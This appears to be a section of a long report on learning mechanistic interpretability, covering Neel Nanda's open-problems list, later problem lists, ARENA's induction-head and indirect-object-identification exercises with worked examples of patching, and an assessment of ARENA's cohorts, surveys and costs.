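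People did more research on the problems than these figures include. An entry appears only if someone who knows about the work leaves a comment and Bailey approves it. For example, the sheet lists nothing for problem 2.20, on whether there is a general pattern to backup heads. Not even *The Hydra Effect* is there, nor is a July 2023 sign-up that appears in the Coda table. Someone who spends an evening guessing what neurons do is also unlikely to report it. Failed projects rarely get a link either, though Nanda had told readers to count them as successes if they learned from them.

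The same figures could overstate the list's influence, because a link doesn't show that the researchers had ever seen the list. The problem about choosing pronouns links to Mathwin's January hackathon entry, which is at least close in time and subject. But the problem about training one model on several algorithmic tasks links to a paper that "may tackle the problem", in the words of whoever added it. This wording suggests that a reader came across the paper and noticed the resemblance.

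The notes people left give more information about who used the list. One person wanted to study the circuits of a game-playing network for a bachelor's thesis. Another was looking at how models close brackets, as a project for a course by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. The partial answer on modular subtraction seems to be a final project from a course at Yale. These are the readers Nanda had in mind, though there are only a handful.

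### For and against the list

The list gave people without a mentor some of Nanda's judgement, along with a warning about difficulty and often a model to start with. Even a poor problem from it was probably better than what most beginners would have invented. In a forum question titled *In your preferred area of AI alignment, what is the simplest concrete unsolved problem?*, someone asked for problems on which a neutral third party could consistently judge whether a proposed solution worked. One answer pointed to Nanda's list.

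By that standard, many of his problems aren't concrete. One is "What's up with few-shot learning? How does it work?", which is about how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Two researchers could easily disagree about whether an answer was complete. "Concrete" here means something closer to "easy to start on". This is fine for learning, but it makes a percentage of solved problems nearly meaningless, which may be why the market counted existing work instead.

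A more serious worry is that such a list steers people towards problems that are easy to start. Nanda acknowledged choosing problems where he thought newcomers could make progress most easily, and said that many important directions were too vague to include. He wrote that algorithmic problems were cleaner than real language models but less useful. By September 2025, Bailey's sheet listed work on a third of the algorithmic problems, including five of the seven for beginners, but on none of the 23 toy language model problems. The list may not be the only cause, since easy problems are also easier to finish and report.

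Nanda's priority was to understand the most advanced AI systems, yet only four of the 339 problems concern models trained on human feedback, which shapes much of the behaviour of chatbots such as ChatGPT. None of the four is rated easier than C. The stars next to the exciting problems also reflected his taste, and the first reason he gave on AXRP for doing this work was that it was fun. One person's taste is a reasonable guide for a first project, but it is a riskier way to direct a field of a few dozen people if many newcomers follow it.

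The list also became outdated quickly. In a 2023 talk meant partly to advertise it, Nanda told the audience to use a newer OpenAI tool instead of Neuroscope, which many of the easiest problems relied on. In July 2024 he added a notice that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems worth working on. His main example of what it lacked was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Bailey's sheet carried no such notice, and at least five people signed up for problems on it after that date, the last of them in May 2025.

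### Two later lists

In 2024, the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a new list. The team had finished several projects and had more ideas than it could pursue. It wrote that lists like Nanda's had been "very useful for people breaking into the field", but that many of their ideas no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier.

Much of Apollo's list concerns sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder also uses a large dictionary of features, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can use it to study what the layer computes. Some of the projects would have looked familiar to Nanda's readers. One was to train good transcoders on GPT-2, and another was to use them to explain indirect object identification again, to a higher standard. Others assumed a good deal more. A sparse autoencoder that turns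 an activation *x* into feature strengths *a*₁, *a*₂, … and then rebuilds it as *x̂* typically learns by minimising

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + …)

The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. Using it amounts to assuming that the strengths follow a Laplace distribution. One project is to work out what distribution they should follow, and whether this leads to a better penalty. Someone who had just finished "Concrete Steps to Get Started" would have had trouble knowing how to start on this project.

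Apollo gave no difficulty ratings, but it named the person behind each idea and invited readers to get in touch, which could be more useful than a rating to a beginner who got a reply. The list worked as an update on the research frontier, but it only partly replaced Nanda's as a starting point for beginners.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, has the same title as Kunvar's table but a very different purpose. It addresses the field as a whole, and its more than two dozen authors include Nanda and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Apollo. It appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Its problems include how to improve the methods, how to apply them to particular scientific and engineering goals, and how to handle the social and political questions the work raises. A research group could spend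 years on any of these. Nanda updated his advice for individual newcomers separately, in a career guide that same year.

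## What the exercises teach: induction heads and the indirect object identification circuit

Nanda wanted people to write GPT-2, learn TransformerLens and get used to the field's main ideas before trying a problem from his list. ARENA's core exercises cover the same material in about the same order. Learners build a small GPT, find the induction heads in a two-layer model, and then reproduce Redwood Research's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. ARENA listed all three as highlights of the second version of its course, and the call for the ninth, running in autumn 2026, has the same topics in the same order. The IOI exercises have often been optional. In 2023 ARENA offered them as one of several two-day projects, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, a course unit with a very similar list of exercises, puts them under optional resources.

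### Building a small GPT

The learner writes the network one piece at a time: the token and position vectors, the attention heads, the MLP, the normalisation steps and the final multiplication that gives the logits. None takes many lines of code, and most of the difficulty is in keeping track of array shapes.

For eight sentences of 15 tokens each, the residual stream is an array of 8 × 15 × 768 numbers. Each attention layer uses it to compute queries and keys, each of shape 8 × 15 × 12 × 64, or 64 numbers per head at every position. Multiplying the queries and keys gives scores of shape 8 × 12 × 15 × 15, or one number per head for every pair of positions in a sentence. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, an account of working through the course alone, Kaieda (2026) reports usually getting stuck on shapes rather than mathematics.

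The learner also has to stop each position from using later ones. The usual method is to set the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The loss at a position is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Without this step, each position can attend to the next token and copy it, so the loss drops towards zero and training appears to go very well. But the model then produces nonsense when it generates new text, because there is no next token to copy.

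At the end of this exercise the learner has a working transformer and can sample from it by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. The learner does not yet know how the trained weights produce the model's predictions.

### Random tokens, written twice

The next model has two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, so everything it does comes from its token and position vectors and its heads. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers report a "near-complete account" of how attention-only models with one or two layers work. The induction head is perhaps their most interesting finding.

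In this exercise, the learner picks *n* tokens at random, writes the same sequence twice and runs the model on it. The first half is unpredictable, so with 50,000 possible tokens, the best a model can do on average is to give them all equal probability, for a loss of ln(50,000), or about 10.8. The first token of the second half is also unpredictable. After that, every token has occurred before, so a model that can look up what followed it last time can predict the next one, and its loss falls sharply. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on grammar or common phrases as it could with ordinary text, so the improvement must come from the repetition.

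To find the heads responsible, suppose the four tokens are "lamp", "otter", "nine" and "blue":

lamp otter nine blue lamp otter nine blue

At the second "otter", an induction head should attend to the first "nine", since "nine" followed "otter" last time. That is three places back, or *n* − 1. A head's induction score is its average attention weight from each token in the second half to the position *n* − 1 places back. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), Redwood's paper on IOI, used 100 random tokens, so it measured attention 99 places back. A head that spread its attention evenly over the sequence would score about 0.007, so a score of 0.5 is very unlikely to be an accident.

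The same run identifies other kinds of head. A head that attends strongly to the position one place back is a previous-token head. One that attends strongly to the position *n* places back, where the earlier copy of the current token is, is a duplicate-token head. Each kind appears as a diagonal stripe in a plot of the attention pattern.

A head can have a high induction score without helping to predict the right token, because the score measures only where the head attends. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether each head's output raised the logit of the token it attended to. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) passed both checks. They were among the five heads with the highest induction scores and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the repeated token.

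Ablation gives more direct evidence. The learner sets one head's output to zero, runs the model again, and compares the loss in each half with its earlier value. Removing an induction head should raise the loss mostly in the second half. But removing one first-layer head raises it there by a similar amount, even though that head's induction score is close to zero.

### Why it takes two heads

The induction head depends on the first-layer head to find the right position. At the second "otter", the induction head's query can match a key that marks a position as coming after an "otter". The right position holds "nine", and at the start of the network its vector contains only "nine" and its place in the sequence, so no key computed from that vector could match.

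The previous-token head solves this by attending from every token to the one before and adding information about that token to the stream. The position of "nine" now also holds, roughly, the information that the previous token was "otter". The induction head's key uses this information to make the match, and its value carries "nine" to the output. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial companion to the exercises, describes the same process as writing, matching and copying. A one-layer model can't do the matching this way because it depends on information that an earlier layer wrote.

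The learner can check this explanation from the weights, without running the model on any text. Let *e*(*a*) be the vector for token *a*. Let *W*OV be the matrix that turns what the previous-token head attends to into what it writes, and let *W*QK be the matrix that the induction head uses to compare a query with a key. If the current token is *a* and some earlier position follows token *b*, this part of the attention score is

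*e*(*a*) · *W*QK · (*e*(*b*) *W*OV)ᵀ / √64

for a head with 64-dimensional queries. If the explanation is right, the score should be highest when *a* and *b* are the same token. A full table for 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries, so it makes sense to test a sample.

Kaieda also lists an exercise on composition scores, which measure how much one head's output lines up with another's input. If the first head writes with matrix *A* and the second reads with matrix *B*, a common version is

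‖*AB*‖ / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖)

where ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The learner compares the result with the value for random matrices of the same shape. A high score means that the two heads have a good channel between them. It takes an experiment on real inputs to find out whether they use it.

The exercises don't take very long. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* reports that the interpretability exercise in Jacob Hilton's curriculum took about eight hours, most of it spent on ARENA's material.

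### Measuring indirect object identification

IOI is a considerably harder exercise, because the model is a real one and its circuit has many more parts. Callum McDougall, who created ARENA and wrote much of its material, says in *How ARENA course material gets made* that he started from a notebook by Nanda and then replicated the paper directly. That notebook, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, uses eight prompts such as

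When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to

where the answer is "Mary". On a similar prompt, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 4.5%. The logits are 18.09 and 15.35, so the logit difference is 2.74.

The eight prompts are four sentences in two versions each, with either name as the giver. In the sentence about Dan and Sid, the logit difference is 1.72 when the right answer is "Dan" and 5.28 when it is "Sid". The logit for "Sid" is raised by about 1.8 relative to "Dan" whoever gives the apple, perhaps because of the name itself or its place in the sentence. Averaging the two versions cancels this bias and leaves 3.50 for the task. Nanda points out that a single bias term at the end of the network raises the logit for "John" by 1 relative to "Mary".

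The average logit difference over all eight prompts is 3.55. Wang and colleagues got 3.56 from 100,000 sentences, a lucky match for Nanda's small sample, since single prompts ranged from 1.7 to 5.8. Wang and colleagues also found that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the same task is only about 80%, probably because the model's top prediction is sometimes neither name. In Nanda's example, "The" was the second most likely prediction.

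Nanda suggests guessing how the model does the task before running anything. His first guess is that the model moves both names to the last position and an MLP deletes the repeated one. His second is that a head at the last position attends to the names, but something stops it from attending to the repeated one. He admits that he is "cheating somewhat", since he knows the answer.

### Direct logit attribution

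The two guesses make different predictions about which components write the answer, and the learner can test this with direct logit attribution. The final residual stream is a sum: the token and position vectors, plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs, plus some constant terms. The logits are almost a linear function of that sum. So if *u*(Mary) and *u*(John) are the vectors that the network uses to compute the two names' logits, each component contributes

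(component's output) · (*u*(Mary) − *u*(John))

and the contributions add up to the logit difference. The "almost" is there because the network rescales the stream just before this step, and the scale depends on the whole stream. The usual fix is to hold the scale at the value it had in the original run.

Wang and colleagues found only a few heads with a large direct effect, all late in the network. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 push towards the right name. They put 0.59 of their attention on it on average and copy what they attend to, which fits Nanda's second guess. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, push quite strongly against the right name, which nobody had predicted. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since a confident mistake incurs a large loss in training.

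Attribution doesn't count the effect a head has through other heads. The first-layer head in the two-layer model would score about zero, and so would whatever stops head 9.9 from attending to "John".

### Patching, with a worked example

To find those earlier heads the learner uses activation patching. The clean prompt is the one above, and the corrupted prompt has Mary giving the bag, so the right answer changes to "John". The learner always measures the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. The score is

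(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and that patching one head brings it to 1. The score is (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6, so this head's output alone restores 60% of the gap. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that restores the whole gap scores 1. Scores can also fall outside this range. If patching another head gave −2.5, the score would be −0.1, meaning that the clean activation slightly lowered the logit difference. The scores for different heads don't have to add up to 1, because patching one head changes what later heads do.

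*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for people outside the field, counts three runs of the model for one patch: one on each of the two prompts and a third with the patch. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at all positions together takes 144 patched runs, plus the two runs that supply the activations. Patching each head separately at each of 15 positions takes 2,160 patched runs, which is still manageable for a model this size.

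A map of the residual stream by layer and position shows roughly how the relevant information moves through the model. In the early layers, it is at the second "John", where the two prompts differ. In layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last word, where the model predicts the next one.

### Path patching and the 26 heads

Ordinary patching can show that head 8.6 matters without showing why, since changing it changes everything downstream. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time, from a sending head to a receiver, such as the queries of 9.9. It goes like this:

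1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output from the altered sentence, while keeping every other head's output as it was. The MLPs recompute as usual. Save what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original once more, put that saved value into the receiver, let everything after it run normally, and measure the logit difference.

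Keeping the other heads fixed in step 2 prevents the change from reaching the receiver through them. Wang and colleagues made the altered sentences from the same templates but used three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

McDougall found that this procedure had many versions, some of them complicated, so he made the simplest one the first exercise, with the final residual stream as the receiver. Learners then move on to queries, keys and values.

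Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found the heads that write the name, then the heads that change the queries of that first group, then the heads that supply values to the second group, and so on towards the start of the network. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each position which token came before |
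| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Stop the name movers from attending to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
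| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The "S" stands for the subject, the person who gives. The paper describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position. Nanda's complaint about the 5% figure in Mathwin's hackathon entry applies here too, because the circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

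One of the experiments is particularly neat. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the second word). To find out, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a version of the sentence in which the first two names had swapped places. The repeated name was still John, but his first mention was now somewhere else. Patching these outputs into the original sentence moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. When they altered the name and left the place alone, it only fell to 1.77. They could approximate all their results with

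logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if that signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is an unrelated one. The place matters more than twice as much as the name.

### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways. They ran it alone by replacing every other head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names.

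Faithfulness is how close the circuit comes to the whole model. It reached 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46.

A circuit is complete if it still agrees with the model after the same heads are removed from both. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, a circuit that includes only one is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that route from both breaks the circuit but not the model. The IOI circuit matched the model well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. However, their search for the worst sets found disagreements of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the paper does not explain them.

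The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing this head as well would change the result. Every head changed it by at least 1% of the original logit difference. Head 11.9 met this low threshold only after they had removed all the name movers and negative heads, when removing it lowered the difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

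The most instructive result in "Interpretability in the Wild" comes from a simpler circuit built for comparison, with 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads and no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the circuit that leaves out half the heads.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made the model rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this without the circuit, but the prediction could still have failed.

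### Where patching and attribution mislead

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the "many subtleties" in applying the method and drawing conclusions from it. Most of them come up in IOI.

The three name movers have the largest direct effect in favour of the right name, but removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads compensated. The best known of these are the backup heads, which one of the November 2022 hackathon teams studied further. Part of the compensation came from the negative heads, which became less negative, and one of them, 10.7, began to favour the right name. Researchers can check for compensation by repeating the attribution after the ablation to see which heads have changed, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads.

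The direction of patching matters for a similar reason. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one in a clean run changes nothing, while restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one isn't enough to bring it back. So the learner should patch in both directions, and try groups of heads as well as single ones. A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, seems to match the directions to the wrong cases. *PatchLens* says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. That is too strong, because the patch may have restored only one of two things the model needed.

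The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. Nanda's version swaps the giver from John to Mary, so both prompts contain a repeated name. A head that only signalled "some name occurs twice" would have the same activation in both runs, and patching it would score zero. If the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names instead, no name would repeat and patching would detect the head. Wang and colleagues didn't take their averages over ordinary IOI sentences for the same reason. A name repeats in every such sentence, so the average would keep that information. Neither kind of prompt is the correct one, so it helps to try more than one and to report exactly how the two prompts differ along with the score.

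The logit difference can also hide how the probability of the right name changes, because it compares two names and ignores every other word. The extra sentence about Mary cut the logit difference by about two-thirds, from 3.55 to 1.23, but cut the probability by only about a quarter, from 0.49 to 0.36. The extra sentence about John barely changed the logit difference but raised the probability to 0.59. Reporting both numbers shows cases like these.

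Labels for heads can also mislead. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 act as induction heads on random tokens, but in IOI their role is to supply output that the S-inhibition heads use to locate the first "John", rather than to copy the next token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the S-inhibition heads do this. Their circuit consists entirely of attention heads, but it depends on the MLPs, which they left running throughout. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, the model's logit difference fell to −1.1.

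### A known answer, with hints

McDougall first replicates a paper, typically over one intense weekend, and then splits his notebook into exercises that each test one idea. He usually adds a hint where he got stuck. He tries to end each section with a plot or some text from a model, which is more satisfying than passing a test. Learners also get heavily annotated solutions.

This works well for learning the tools. If a learner's plot of the name movers looks nothing like the one in the solution, the learner's code is wrong, and they can probably find the bug within an hour. A researcher with a strange plot has to consider whether the code is wrong, the method is misleading or the model really is strange. The exercises are quick because they remove this uncertainty, which is most of what makes research difficult.

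Learners also work on a question that someone else has chosen. Wang and colleagues picked IOI partly because a simple algorithm solves it, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used it again in 2026 partly because answers are easy to score and there is a literature to compare with. McDougall wants active research areas that need little computing power, and the newer sets in *New ARENA material* include one on linear probes. He decided against exercises on causal tracing, partly because it was no longer very active and partly because it is "high on rigour and careful execution" and didn't seem very satisfying to implement. That is a sensible decision for a teacher, but it means that learners mostly see questions that had a good answer and get little practice at the dull, careful work of checking whether an answer is good.

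The tests check that a function returns the right numbers, but they can't check whether those numbers support a claim. Alex Foote's mistake at the first hackathon, altering words that could not affect the neuron, would have passed any such test. Nanda says in his notebook that he will "skimp on rigour" to get suggestive evidence quickly. McDougall's exercises go further, and he mentions building a function that reproduces the paper's minimality chart. The circuit passed the minimality test but did badly in the search for the worst sets of heads, so an exercise on that search would teach more about doubting a result.

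Since the answer is so well known, reaching it is also weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the IOI circuit, recited the main classes of head and mentioned TransformerLens tutorials. It also wrongly credited the IOI paper to Anthropic and said that the S-inhibition heads lower the wrong name's logit. According to the IOI paper, these heads change where the name movers look. Nanda's two guesses were about this distinction, and a learner who has done the path patching exercises should be able to catch GPT-5's mistake about the S-inhibition heads.

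The capstone project is the first time the course has learners write up a result for readers who don't already know the answer. For it, ARENA suggests using the IOI method on another circuit or improving path patching. Some learners start earlier. Kaieda worked through the exercises with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and used it to set up experiments that the course didn't ask for. By August 2026 Kaieda was preparing articles on two of the findings: GPT-2 keeps working after an attention head is removed, and two tools for measuring whether a head is important gave opposite results.

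## ARENA as a bootcamp and a public course, 2023 to 2026

Callum McDougall and his colleagues combined MLAB's pair programming, Hilton's curriculum and Nanda's notebooks into a repeatable course, and put the exercises online for everyone else.

The second course ran for six weeks in London from 22 May 2023, in an office shared with MATS (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023, *ARENA 2.0*). The third, in January 2024, had only 11 people. A new team under Chloe Li took over for ARENA 4.0 that September and tripled the intake to 33. ARENA has since run two or three courses a year with just under 30 people on each, and the ninth course began on 5 October 2026. The courses now last five weeks, and the first week is an optional review of the basics. They take place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that also houses Apollo Research and BlueDot. ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals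 but does not provide a stipend.

### How a day works

The day starts with a lecture on the ideas behind that day's exercises. For the third course, ARENA planned lectures of 15 minutes to an hour. Participants then work through the exercises in pairs, sharing one piece of code so that one can type while the other checks and asks questions. Teaching assistants are in the room, and participants can call one over on Slack. Everyone ends the day with a two-minute feedback form. ARENA runs the answers about that day's partner through an algorithm to try to pair people who work well together.

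Pair programming seems to help most when people get stuck. One participant in ARENA 5.0 said partners had made up for gaps in their knowledge of PyTorch, and another had been losing momentum after a week of working through the same material alone at home. Most participants in ARENA 8.0 liked pair programming, but they disagreed about it more than about anything else. About ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, usually because they went too fast, and about as many praised them.

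The interpretability week is particularly crowded. Participants do a set of core exercises and then choose from many optional ones, most of which they won't have time for. Several people in ARENA 8.0 reported that they or others finished only about half of the intended material. Two people who took ARENA may therefore have done quite different exercises.

### The 2023 ratings, and a criticism from the organisers

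The 2023 course had 24 days of teaching before the capstone: 5 on the basics, 8 on transformers and interpretability, 7 on reinforcement learning, and 4 on training at scale (training large models across many GPUs). Participants liked the interpretability chapter best, giving it a median score of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. Reinforcement learning and training at scale were the weakest chapters. Both had a median of 7 for challenge, but reinforcement learning scored 6 for structure and training at scale scored 5.

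Only about 16 people answered the survey, but a gap of three or four points between medians is large on a ten-point scale. McDougall and O'Rourke attribute much of the gap to testing, because many more people had tried out the earlier chapters. Participants also complained that some of the weaker material relied on existing software libraries, which hid the details they had come to learn. In the interpretability chapter, by contrast, they built the transformer themselves.

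McDougall and O'Rourke were less pleased with how much of the course interpretability took up. They emphasised it because beginners get quick feedback, need little prior knowledge or computing power, and have plenty of open problems to work on. But they also wrote that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because of "the abundance of educational material from programs like ARENA". Course organisers rarely volunteer such admissions, though this one also implies that ARENA is influential, and they gave no figures to support it. Still, they knew the new researchers well, and they thought some were choosing interpretability because they had been taught it.

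To address this, they planned to teach more techniques that use a model's internals without trying to explain them, such as inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. They would also give more attention to other approaches to alignment, including adversarial training and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily check), mainly through the projects at the end of the course. They planned to drop the separate chapter on training at scale and move its essential parts elsewhere.

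McDougall and O'Rourke were more cautious about writing new exercises. The third course would not have its own material on scalable oversight, adversarial attacks or evaluations. They wanted help from experts first, and they worried that good public teaching material on any of these subjects might also speed up AI capabilities research.

ARENA carried out part of this plan. The third course covered steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The fourth had a whole week on evaluations, which the new team added because it knew of no good teaching material on the subject. Interpretability fell from a third of the taught days (8 of 24) to a quarter (5 of 20). Three years on, the course still had little on scalable oversight or red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), both of which McDougall and O'Rourke had wanted to add. These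 were among the most common answers when ARENA asked the participants in 8.0 what else they wanted.

One participant in ARENA 8.0 also asked whether the program should put less emphasis on interpretability, given what the industry now wanted. ARENA had just added a chapter on alignment science, along with newer interpretability methods.

### Applications and self-rated skill, 2025 and 2026

From ARENA 5.0 onwards, participants rated their interpretability skill from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) at the start and end of the course. ARENA also asked them which part they liked best. The table below leaves out the fourth course, because ARENA measured skill only at the end and on a seven-point scale, and the ninth, because it has only just started.

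| Course | Dates | Applications | Participants | Skill before | Skill after | Interpretability was favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | April–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 8 of 28 |
| 6.0 | September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 8 of 27 |
| 7.0 | January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 15 of 29 |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 9 of 26 |

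Applications doubled between ARENA 6.0 and 8.0, while the number of places stayed about the same. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA calls itself "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", and a beginner who has just heard of TransformerLens is much more likely to use the free public course.

Interpretability was by far the most popular part of ARENA 7.0, with reinforcement learning second at five votes. Interpretability tied with the capstone in 5.0, lost to reinforcement learning by one vote in 6.0 and beat it by one in 8.0. With groups this small, a couple of participants can change the order.

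The table uses each cohort's own report because the reports don't always agree. The 6.0 report gives that cohort's average enjoyment as 8.9 out of 10, but the 7.0 report gives it as 8.7. The 7.0 report also lowers the number of applications for 5.0 from about 350 to about 330. The 6.0 report has two starting scores for interpretability, 3.7 and 3.4, and two for evaluations, 4.2 and 3.9. The lower figure in each pair matches the 5.0 report, so somebody probably reused the old text without updating the numbers. For 8.0, the final skill score is 6.4 in the summary and 6.3 further down, and the number of offers is 30 in one place and 35 in another. The 35 is more likely, since eight people dropped out beforehand and 27 started. None of these discrepancies matters much, but they're about as large as some of the differences between cohorts that ARENA comments on.

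### What the ratings can show

Participants almost certainly learned something. They worked full-time for weeks with teachers on hand, and their average self-rating rose by between 2.4 and 3.3 points in all four groups.

It's much harder to tell how much they learned. Suppose someone rates themselves a 4 on arrival, discovers during the course that they were really a 2, and leaves as a 6. The surveys record a gain of 2, but the real gain was 4. Some participants in 6.0 raised this problem, and ARENA accepted that it had no robust way to solve it. The bias could also go the other way, because people who have just enjoyed five funded weeks in London will want to believe they improved.

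ARENA tried to find out which it was by asking people at the end how accurately they had rated their skills at the start. In 7.0, roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In 8.0, most thought their ratings had been about right, two thought they had been too high, and a sizeable minority thought they had been too low. If that minority was right, the 8.0 figures overstate the gain. A simpler fix would be to have people rate their present and earlier skills on the last day, so that they apply the same standard to both.

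The comparison between cohorts is even weaker. ARENA called the results of 7.0 the best since the current staff took over. The gain in interpretability was 3.3 points, compared with 2.4 in 6.0. ARENA didn't publish how much individual gains varied, but if their standard deviation was 2 points, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 1 point between two groups of this size. A stronger intake could also explain the difference.

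Participants gave higher scores when asked about a specific task. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 in ARENA 7.0 and from 4.3 to 7.9 in ARENA 8.0. Since the exercises rehearse this task on known circuits, the scores are poor evidence that people could find a new one. In its reports on 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, but not 8.0, ARENA wrote that the week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners" who could contribute to interpretability research, alone or with others. One week of teaching and a self-rating of 6 or 7 are weak support for that claim.

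Without a comparison group, the ratings also don't show how much these people would have learned anyway. ARENA selects people who can already program and who care about AI safety, and many of them would presumably have kept studying. It does ask how long they would have needed to learn the material alone, though their answers are guesses about something they never tried. For the interpretability week, the average answer was 3.7 weeks in ARENA 4.0, between 3.1 and 3.5 in the next three courses, and 2.4 in 8.0. Part of the fall may be due to better AI programming assistants and to the people who only got through half the material. One person in 8.0 thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen", rather than speed.

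The job figures have the same weakness. Six participants in 8.0 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up when the course ended, but all six had accepted or received their offers before it started. Two people entered hiring processes because they were at ARENA, which is better evidence of the course's effect, but the number is small.

ARENA could easily find a comparison group among the more than 500 people who applied for 8.0 without getting a place. It could send the same two surveys to the 30 who came closest or, better, give both groups a short practical test before and after the course. In 2023, McDougall and O'Rourke already wanted measures other than self-reports, including a way to mark capstones on depth, originality and whether others could replicate the results. The later evaluations still rely mainly on surveys.

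Without a comparison, it is also hard to judge whether the course is worth the money. When ARENA published its results for 4.0, a reader asked what the course had cost, and said that five weeks with all expenses paid was not a particularly cheap way to learn that AI safety isn't for you, compared with an Apart hackathon. ARENA reasonably answered that it was highly selective, paid no stipends and taught far more than a hackathon could, but it didn't give a figure. Another commenter found a public grant of £245,895 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. If that paid for 4.0 and nothing else, it comes to about £7,450 per participant. The next grant, in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* (2025), was £817,200 and seems to have covered several courses.

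Whether £7,450 is a good price depends almost entirely on what the participants would have done without the course. It's probably a bargain if one participant in ten becomes a researcher because of the course, but rather expensive if it only saves each participant a month of study.

### The capstone as a first project

The last week is for the capstone, which is many participants' first piece of research in the field. ARENA has never settled on what the capstone should be. In the third course, participants replicated a paper and extended it if there was time. By 2026, ARENA officially described the capstone as a one-week research project. But elsewhere in its call for the ninth course, ARENA still tells applicants that they will choose a paper and replicate its results, or do another well-scoped project if they are excited about it. Its first suggestion is still to use the IOI method on a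 different circuit, which is similar to Nanda's earlier advice that beginners reproduce a paper and extend it.

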